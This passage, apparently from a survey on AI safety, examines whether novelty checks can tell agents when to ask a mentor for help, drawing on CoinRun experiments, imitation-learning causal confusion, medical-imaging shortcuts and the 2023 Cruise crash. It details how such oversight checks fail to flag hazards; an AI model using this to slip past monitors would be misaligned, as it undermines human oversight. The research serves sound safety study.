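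The designer also has to know which feature to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't need this knowledge. The method still assumes that the agent can train on levels where the two goals differ, and that the reward is correct there. If no such levels are available before deployment, the paper suggests other assumptions may be necessary and cites the work of Trinh and colleagues as an example.

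When the hazard is a catastrophe, training may not be able to include even a small amount of variety. These experiments usually use 100,000 training levels, and two percent of that is 2,000 levels. That many are easy to create in a game, but nobody can let a ship's autopilot learn from 2,000 collisions. A simulator could supply the collisions only if its designer already knew that boats mattered.

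### Adding a familiarity check

Trinh and colleagues trained one agent with the coin always at the far right and another, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, it computed a novelty score and took the mentor's action if the score was above a threshold. Otherwise it took its own. The agent didn't learn from the mentor's actions, so the experiment tested the novelty check without the learning that the safety proofs also rely on.

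Five of the scores came from the agent's action distribution. Write pₐ for the probability of action *a*, zₐ for its logit, and *A* for the action that the agent drew at random from this distribution. With higher values meaning more novel, the scores were:

- Highest probability: 1 − maxₐ pₐ
- Highest logit: −maxₐ zₐ
- Probability of the drawn action: 1 − p_A
- Logit of the drawn action: −z_A
- Entropy: −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ, which is largest when all actions are equally likely

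All five measure uncertainty about which action to take. An agent that has learned to run right can be certain of that action whether or not it has just reached a coin.

Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds using scores from the training levels. When 20% of training steps scored above the threshold, the agent asked on very nearly 20% of test steps, and other percentages matched just as closely. By these scores, the test levels as a whole looked no more novel than the training levels. This is partly reasonable, because much of a test level resembles training, but the agent also asked in the wrong places.

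The agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, though the coin's position was what had changed from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent registers at the wall that there is no coin and that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the agent to expect a coin, is that it had little or no experience of acting after reaching the wall, because in training the level ended when it reached the coin there.

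They next tried Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network *g* to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a central point *c*. The novelty score is the distance from that point:

novelty = ‖g(x) − c‖

One version took the raw image as its input *x*, and the other took latent features from the next-to-last layer of the agent's network.

With every method, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. When the methods asked equally often, Deep-SVDD on latent features did clearly better than the five action scores, while Deep-SVDD on raw images did only slightly better. But an agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, significantly outperformed the action scores and did about as well as Deep-SVDD. Deep-SVDD on latent features spread its requests over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those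 requests and a coin in the middle.

Random requests probably did well because they came early enough. If a coin is in view for 30 steps and the agent asks at random on 10% of steps, it asks three times on average in that time and has a 96% chance of asking at least once. An agent that saves the same number of requests for the wall doesn't ask at all during those 30 steps.

Any help from a better player tends to raise the score, so an improvement over the unaided agent doesn't show that the check detected anything. The check provides evidence of detection only if it raises the score more than random requests made at the same rate.

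### Does the network represent the coin?

To find out how much better a check could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two request policies directly on the test levels to decide, at each step, whether the agent or the mentor would act. One policy received the raw image and the other the agent's latent features. No designer could train on the test levels before deployment, but the results give an idea of how well a check could work with each input.

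Both policies did far better than every other method and better than the mentor playing alone, so the mentor was far from perfect. The safety proofs use the mentor's performance as the benchmark, but in CoinRun two imperfect players who divided the work well did better than the stronger player did alone.

The two policies asked at different times:

| Input to the request policy | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
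|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that used raw images consistently requested help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The policy that used latent features tended to request help near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Coins often lay on ledges, so this strategy worked well without any information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation does not capture the coin at all, which would explain why scores based on that representation failed.

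This evidence is indirect because the request policy was itself a network trained by reinforcement learning and may have learned a shortcut of its own. Once it earned most of the available reward by asking near ledges, it could gain little more by learning to detect a faint coin signal in the latent features. Its success also shows that a rule that ignores the coin can be very useful, so its failure to use the coin is weak evidence that it couldn't have.

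The percentages don't show whether the policy was responding to the coin either. It asked more than twice as often without the coin, but scenes with and without a coin may also differ in their ledges and obstacles, which could explain the gap. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare scenes that are identical except for the coin.

Behaviour is a poor guide to what a network represents. The actor ran through the permeable wall every time, but the critic's estimate peaked at the wall, and the two share the same image-processing layers. Those layers could also contain information about the coin that neither the actor nor the critic uses. Trinh and colleagues examined only the next-to-last layer, so an earlier layer could have retained information about the coin too.

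Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether CoinRun agents ignore the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their original agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it had been collecting coins only by running into them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have. Their attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the critic's estimate, marked the end wall strongly and the coin occasionally.

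The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Trinh and colleagues suggest. The coin has little effect on what these agents do, but its feature may be either absent from the representation or present and underweighted. A linear probe for the coin or the matched-scene test would help show which. The matched-scene test is easy in a game because researchers can delete the coin from an image. The critic's insensitivity to the coin is similar evidence, but it concerns a single output number rather than the representation.

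Keeping the coin in the input isn't enough for a novelty score to work. Deep-SVDD on raw images did no better than random requests, even though the request policy that saw the image found the coin easily. Trinh and colleagues suggest this may be because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the ground, the background and the monsters.

### Mistakes that the agent can undo

An agent that misses the coin gets 0 points instead of 10 but starts the next level unharmed. It can often recover within the same level. The action scores raised the reward even though most requests came at the far wall, so the mentor must sometimes have led the agent back to a coin it had passed. If passing the coin had caused a catastrophe, those requests would have come too late to help.

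CoinRun is still a useful test of the mechanism. When the agent reaches a coin in the middle of a level, the mentor gives different advice than it would for the same scene without the coin, and following the wrong advice leads to a worse result. Local generalization therefore requires some distance between the two scenes. The experiment indicates that practical scores don't put enough distance between them, but we can't learn from it how often such a failure would cause irreparable harm.

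Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a loss that can be permanent. Their agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continuously in a world that never resets. As it got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the agent drove them to extinction.

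This experiment had no mentor, and it measured trees and rewards rather than novelty. A familiarity check might have worked there, because the untrained agent rarely chopped anything and so usually saw all ten trees. A grid with two trees left would have been new and visibly different. The trees also affected the reward from the start, unlike a hazard that never changed the right answer in training.

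### The follow-up in 19 environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the 2024 experiment, extended the work to 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. As before, one agent trained on the original tasks and asked for help on changed ones. The group compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for requesting help.

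This time each step taken by the mentor had a price. With *R* for the reward of the step, R̄ for the mentor's average reward per step, and α for the price of help, the net reward of such a step was

R − α · R̄

At α = 1, an agent that always hands over to the mentor earns about zero on average. Danesh and colleagues combined the results for several values of α into one number per method.

They also had to choose thresholds without seeing the changed tasks, so they simulated the test on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the mentor. For the real test, they used the threshold that had worked best in the simulation.

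The earlier result partly held up, as random requests again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19. Danesh and colleagues also trained request policies directly on the changed tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, these policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when it contained only the agent's hidden features or action probabilities. This fits the view that an agent trained only to perform a task doesn't retain everything it needs to judge when to ask.

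Scores based on the action distribution significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep-SVDD on latent features had beaten them in the 2024 experiment. But the benchmark doesn't retest the missed coin, because its version of CoinRun changes from easy levels to hard ones and the coin stays at the end of the level. An agent in a harder level may well be uncertain about its next jump, which action scores can detect.

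The robot tasks suggest that a poor result doesn't always mean that information is missing. A simulated arm had to handle objects with unfamiliar shapes and colours. On a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best ordinary method scored 0.73. A request policy trained on the changed task scored 0.83, although its only input was the agent's action probabilities. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information that a simple threshold on a confidence score didn't use. On the other four robot tasks, the gap between the best ordinary method and the policies trained on the changed tasks was larger, at 21% to 40%.

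One of the grid worlds, LavaGap, comes closer to a real hazard because stepping into lava is fatal. The agent trained on a small grid and then faced a larger one. Two practical methods came close to the policies trained on the changed task: Deep-SVDD on the agent's hidden features and action probabilities, and the margin between the two most likely actions. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to a clean separation between confident moves and uncertain ones near the lava.

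The lava had been just as deadly in training, so the agent had a strong incentive to represent it. The result is encouraging for known hazards in new arrangements, but it is much weaker evidence about hazards that the agent has never encountered or that never affected its reward.

All these comparisons use the reward the agent and its mentor earned together, so a method can do well by asking for help with a difficult jump and still miss a rare danger. Danesh and colleagues used novelty scores to decide when to ask, but they didn't report how well each score separated dangerous situations from safe ones.

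### Braking for the brake light

An agent can also learn by imitating recordings of an expert. This is closer to the safety proofs, in which the agent learns what its mentor would do and never observes a payoff. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and the cause is a pedestrian on the road.

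An example with invented numbers shows why this shortcut looks good in testing. Suppose a driver brakes 20 times in 10,000 video frames, for 50 frames each time, and the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it. That is 40 errors, so the rule is 99.6% accurate on the recordings. But a car that follows the rule and starts with the light off never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

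The driving network's own actions control the light, so the shortcut stops working as soon as the network starts driving. The image classifiers described earlier had no such influence on their backgrounds.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem by displaying the previous action as a small symbol on the screen of three Atari games, and by adding it to the inputs of two simpler control tasks. The imitators then needed many more demonstrations to play as well as before, or never managed it. In the game Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than the ordinary network did, yet it played worse.

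They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Only some of the networks received a history of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

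The history improved prediction but made the driving worse. de Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. However, the collision counts varied widely, with a spread of 5.72 around the average of 6.49, and the experiment wasn't designed to isolate the cause.

Whether a familiarity check would catch the pedestrian depends on which recorded scenes it uses for comparison and what its representation retains. The recordings include a pedestrian while the light is off, on the first frame of a braking episode, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour score could rate the scene as familiar. The check in the 2025 safety proof would compare it only with scenes where the driver kept going. If the representation retains the pedestrian, none of those scenes is nearby, and the agent asks for help. But if it retains only the light, every clear road with the light off is at distance 0, and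 the car drives on.

de Haan and colleagues use a score of a different kind to choose their questions to the expert. They assume that the input consists of separate variables, such as the light and the pedestrian, and train one network that can act on any subset *G* of them. With π_G for the action probabilities based on that subset and π_mix for their average over all subsets, the score of an input *x* is

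D(x) = average over G of KL(π_G(x), π_mix(x))

KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is 0 when they are the same. Suppose a policy that uses only the pedestrian gives braking a probability of 0.99, while a policy that uses only the light gives it 0.01. Their average is 0.5, and the score is 0.64. On a clear road with the light off, both policies keep driving, so the score is close to 0.

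This score measures how much the policies disagree, not how far a scene is from the recordings, so it can be high even for a scene that occurs in them. The networks in the ensembles that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested could all rely on the same shortcut, whereas here some of the policies have to manage without the light. But this works only if the pedestrian is one of the separate variables. De Haan and colleagues use the score to pick informative questions during learning, not to decide when a finished agent should hand over control.

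Later work still uses the brake light as a standard example. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and also turns on the light. If the recordings don't show the hazard, no novelty score computed from them can respond to it directly. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses a more hopeful case, where the hazard is visible but the network attends to something else. It records where human players look and trains the network's representation to reflect their gaze. Both papers aim to improve the agent's actions rather than a novelty score.

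### Atari agents that follow the wrong paddle

Agents trained by reinforcement learning on unmodified games can also rely on shortcuts. In Pong, two players return a ball with paddles, and the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position shows roughly how high the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that use the opponent's paddle position instead of watching the ball.

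Researchers built a collection of modified games by changing values in the games' memory. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but it removes the shortcut. In other versions, the cars on a road stop moving or the enemies disappear.

Blüml and colleagues tested roughly eight kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. They chose simplifications so that a lower score would point to a shortcut rather than a harder task, and they checked this with 128 human players on 15 games. Every kind of agent lost a significant part of its score overall. Agents that receive a list of objects rather than raw pixels lost the least, about 20%. One agent with a more complex network still scored above human level on average.

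These experiments measured game scores, not novelty. A still paddle in Pong looks normal in any single image, and only its position relative to the ball is unusual. A novelty score would have to respond to that combination, much like a detector shown a mismatched digit and photograph. The games where the danger disappears pose the opposite problem, because an agent that asked for help there would take up the mentor's time without being any safer.

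Maps of the image regions that influenced the Pong agents' actions highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would have thought the agents were playing properly. The CoinRun maps occasionally highlighted the coin, but the Pong result makes this poor evidence that the agent used the coin as a person would.

### Agents built on language models

An agent can learn to ask for help even when it doesn't need any. In 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of simple sums with two unknown values. In each example, the model asked for both values and then gave the answer. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. Every example had included a question, so the examples fitted the rule "ask at least once" as well as the rule "ask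 for what is missing".

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests the same judgement in agents that write software and query databases. Each task lacks three to five separate pieces of information, called blockers, and the agent needs a specific question to obtain each one. The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, takes into account both the share of blockers the agent finds and the share of its questions that are useful. Suppose an agent faces four blockers and asks eight questions, three of which each resolve a blocker. It finds 75% of the blockers, but only 37.5% of its questions are useful, and the usual F1 formula gives

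2 · 0.75 · 0.375 / (0.75 + 0.375) = 0.5

The benchmark penalizes needless requests as well as missed ones, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. Training agents with a reward based on Ask-F1 improved both parts of the measure and raised the share of tasks they completed.

The benchmark evaluates an agent's questions rather than a novelty score, and missing information differs from an unfamiliar hazard. But it suggests that training can teach an agent when to ask, provided the designers can identify in advance what the agent should ask about. The request policies that Trinh and colleagues trained on the test levels had a similar advantage.

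## Cases from medicine and driving

Designers of real systems often find out only afterwards what the system should have flagged. In the cases below, investigations of medical models and a self-driving car found ordinary-looking inputs whose risk differed from what the system's training or design implied. The stakes are higher than in the bird pictures and video games. The investigators seldom recorded a novelty score, so it is mostly conjecture that a familiarity check would have accepted these inputs.

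### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem the project ran into. One method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the other patients.

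The rule correctly described the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered asthmatics' death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUROC of 0.86 for ranking patients who died above survivors, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still decided against testing the networks on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as deleting the asthma entry, but they worried about similar patterns that they couldn't see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. Logistic regression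 had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. It reached an AUROC of 0.857 and learned the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspect these patterns have the same cause.

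The difficulty is that the model's prediction and the hospital's decision concern different actions. For a patient with record *x*, the model learns

P(death | x, the care that patients like x received)

but a decision to send the patient home depends on

P(death | x, sent home)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die without it. The model's prediction of 6% is correct for asthmatics who receive intensive care but dangerously low for those who don't. Testing on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because the asthmatics among them also received intensive care. A novelty score may not reveal it either. Asthma is one of the 46 recorded features, and the training data contain asthmatics, so even a perfect OOD detector should accept another one. The case distinguishes hazard from novelty and error, because the action is dangerous even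 though the patient is familiar and the prediction passes its test.

The check in the 2025 safety proof might do better, because it uses only earlier cases in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If doctors never sent asthmatics home, the nearest supporting case for doing so would be a patient without asthma. The result depends on how heavily asthma counts in the distance. Two patients who differ by 0.3 on each of the other 45 features are 2.01 apart before asthma is counted. A difference of 1 in the asthma entry raises the distance only to 2.25, so the case would still pass with a threshold of 2.5.

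No patient came to harm. The evidence about the neural networks is indirect. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule because the rule-based method had. In *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) changed this to "probably". "Probably" seems right, although two other kinds of model learned the same pattern.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

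Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which can be visible on a chest X-ray. A network that recognizes collapsed lungs by their drains will tend to miss untreated patients. These patients most need help, because a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one.

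| Collapsed lungs | Share of cases in the test set | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The positive predictive value is the share of the network's positive results that are correct. The overall AUROC was 0.87, which matched earlier published results and did not reveal the gap. (The three AUROC figures probably don't cover the same images, because if they did, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, or about 0.91.) In an emergency department, where most patients with a collapsed lung have not yet been treated, 0.77 would be more relevant.

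The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because untreated cases may also be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in a network for hip fractures, where no shortcut was known. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides a more direct test. Models for collapsed lungs performed differently on men and women, who also differed in how often they had drains. When the researchers balanced the data by drain, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that drains caused a large part of the difference, though some of it may remain.

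Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used the network's representations to sort the collapsed-lung images into clusters. They compared a cluster in which the network made many errors with one in which it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. The representation therefore separated many untreated cases from treated ones, which seems promising for a familiarity check.

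But a novelty score would compare a new X-ray with every training image, including those of healthy chests, most of which also have no drain. An untreated collapsed lung could be far from the treated ones and still be close to the healthy chests. The check would then rate it as familiar, and the network would classify it as healthy. The clusters don't show whether this happens, because they contained only collapsed lungs.

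Newer medical models can also fail seriously on some diagnoses despite a good average. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) audits models that accept both images and text, including some adapted to medicine, and reports that performance fell drastically on particular findings. Labels in the ChestX-ray14 dataset come from written reports and can be wrong, so the researchers repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, because differences in illness between groups can create a false gap in performance. However, a failure on one diagnosis may have causes other than a shortcut.

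### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

Drains are medically connected to collapsed lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied a less relevant cue, the hospital where the X-ray was taken. They used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

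A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. On each original source separately, it reached 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It therefore did at least as well in Indiana as on either original source, and the 0.931 was misleading. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test.

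To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. Each set had 10,000 patients from each source and the same overall pneumonia rate.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, same two sources | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
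| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on familiar hospitals and the worse it did on the new one. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop at a new hospital alone, because the researchers controlled the strength of the cue. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the same pattern appeared in both directions.

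The network's features also varied more by hospital than by pneumonia, and the Mount Sinai images were largely separate from the rest. A familiarity check based on these features might send almost every image from a new hospital to a radiologist, which would waste time but do no harm. A change of patients at a familiar hospital would be harder to detect. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, partly because the two used scanners from different manufacturers. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% on the wards.

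Suppose the hospital moved an emergency scanner to a ward with much sicker patients. Its images would look the same, so the novelty check would be unlikely to flag them for review, but a network that had learned to associate that scanner with less pneumonia would underestimate the risk. This example is hypothetical because Zech and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy and didn't test a novelty score.

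### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) reproduced this design. Its first dataset combined ChestX-ray14 with 408 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites. The second combined 96,270 images without COVID-19 from one Spanish hospital with 1,596 images of COVID-19 patients from a hospital system in the same region.

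DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Since chance is 0.5, the networks lost about half to three-fifths of their advantage over chance. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in the definition of a case don't explain it.

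They then altered individual images. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. In one image of a COVID-19 patient, replacing the marker with one from an uninfected patient's image cut the network's odds of COVID-19 by a factor of nearly 280. The network still predicted COVID-19 because its initial odds were extremely high. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This test shows that the marker itself affected the output, which a drop in accuracy at another hospital would not show.

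The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make images from one group resemble those from the other, and it changed the lungs as well as the markers. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. They warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also exists there, such as the patient's position.

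Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect whether differences in sharpness or contrast reveal the diagnosis. The networks detected such differences in COVIDx, an open dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the shortcuts the networks were trained to detect, and a designer might not think to include side markers. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a 2025 paper, names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models one year into the pandemic.

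In the pandemic datasets, swapping the marker changes the network's output greatly, even though the lungs and the patient's risk stay the same. A familiarity check that uses the logits could therefore react to the marker. The safety guarantee requires the opposite test, in which the marker stays the same and the lungs change from healthy to diseased.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic may be sensible after a side impact, but it was dangerous with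 a person under the car.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence of events from a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis, both commissioned by Cruise.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, though it still recognizes her intermittently |
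| −0.78 | She enters its lane; braking at once would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel triggers a fault mode, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

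Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before it moved again. This was a much better time to involve a human than before the crash. A person could not have responded in the 0.78 seconds before impact, but the stationary car could have waited for an answer, although it would have blocked traffic.

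The car eventually stopped because it responded to a spinning wheel, a physical effect of dragging the woman, and not to a strange image. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Without the spinning wheel, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. A monitor that responds to the consequences of an action can limit the harm, but this one reacted only after the car had dragged her for about four seconds.

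None of these reports establishes shortcut learning as the cause. They describe how the car's body blocked some of its laser sensors' view, the software lost track of the pedestrian, and a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman attributes the crash partly to gaps in what the system could do. The case shows a safe routine applied to a situation with a different risk, but there is no evidence about which features a network had learned or how familiar the scene was to it.

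NHTSA's summary quotes Cruise's description of the defect, so the agreement between the two documents isn't independent confirmation. The physical details are also uncertain. Cruise describes a pedestrian on the ground in front of the car, while Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on its hood before it ran over her.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a one-million-mile test drive would have only about a 1% to 10% chance of including one. Cruise needed about three weeks of searching its driving records and running simulations to make the estimate, even though it knew what to look for. It updated its software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary in the same situation, but that is little evidence of how the car would handle a hazard that is still unknown.

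### Would a novelty score have raised the alarm?

A case supports the worry about familiarity checks only if it shows that the risk changed, that a learned feature led the system to miss the change, and that a novelty score fixed in advance would have accepted the input. The asthma case is strong evidence of the first, and the marker swap and the controlled pneumonia rates are strong evidence of the second. The third is mostly inferred from the networks' errors. But a network can misread an image that a separate detector would flag as novel, so a wrong answer doesn't imply a low novelty score.

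*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) cites Wiles and colleagues for the claim that distance-based detectors find stark outliers but are less reliable at detecting subtle changes in how an image was taken. Such changes can lower accuracy without triggering an alarm. The paper also notes that training tends to make networks less sensitive to variation irrelevant to the task, which makes the resulting failures harder to find by clustering representations. This supports the idea that a check could miss a new scanner setting, but a scanner setting isn't a hazard like an untreated lung.

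Retrospective cases also don't show how common these failures are. Accidents are investigated, but there is usually no report when a system alerts a person in time. Researchers who look for failures will find the ones they can recognize, as the radiologist did with drains. So we can't estimate from these cases how many dangerous inputs a check would catch.

Computing a score after the fact can overstate the protection it would have given. An engineer who can choose among several scores, many network layers and any number of thresholds could almost certainly find a combination that flags the pedestrian or the untreated lung. Finding one would be weak evidence that the method protects against a hazard nobody has identified yet.

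The drain study's data would suit a fairer test, because the X-rays are public and a radiologist has already labelled the dangerous cases. Researchers could choose a novelty check and set its threshold on ordinary training images, without looking at the untreated collapsed lungs. They would then count the untreated cases that the network classifies as healthy and the check accepts as familiar. Suppose there are 100 untreated cases, the network misses 40, and the check accepts 38 of those 40. The combined system would send 38 patients away without a radiologist's review. If the check accepted only 5 of the 40, and still accepted most healthy chests, it would have caught most of the cases the network missed, even though the network relied on a shortcut.

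## Tests of remedies: making the network's distance follow the hazard

A familiarity check that caught 35 of the 40 collapsed lungs a network missed would be well worth having. Defenders of such checks can therefore argue that the distance only has to be rarely badly wrong where the agent makes mistakes, even if it doesn't follow the risk everywhere. Last-layer retraining showed that networks often keep features they hardly use, and a nearest-neighbour score on a frozen pretrained network missed fewer than 5% of the birdless scenes in Waterbirds. A designer might close the remaining gap by preserving more of the input, training on broader data or adding a separate monitor.

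### Preserving distances inside the network

One repair for feature collapse is to forbid it. A network approximately preserves distances if there are positive numbers *A* and *B* such that, for any two inputs,

A · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ B · d(x, x′)

The left half prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different representations. The right half keeps a small change to the input, such as camera noise, from moving the representation far.

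*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced a method that aims at this bound, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, tested it more widely. It applies to networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. Suppose that when the input moves by some distance, the correction moves by at most α times that distance, with α below 1. Each block then multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α, so for *m* blocks

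A = (1 − α)ᵐ and B = (1 + α)ᵐ

Spectral normalization limits α by scaling down a layer's weights whenever they could stretch a vector by more than a chosen factor. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, *A* is about 0.001 and *B* is about 58.

If *d* were the true distance that the safety proof needs, this would remove the constant δ from the earlier bound and leave only the factor c = 1/A. Here c would be 1,024, so the designer would have to divide the threshold by 1,024 and accept many more questions.

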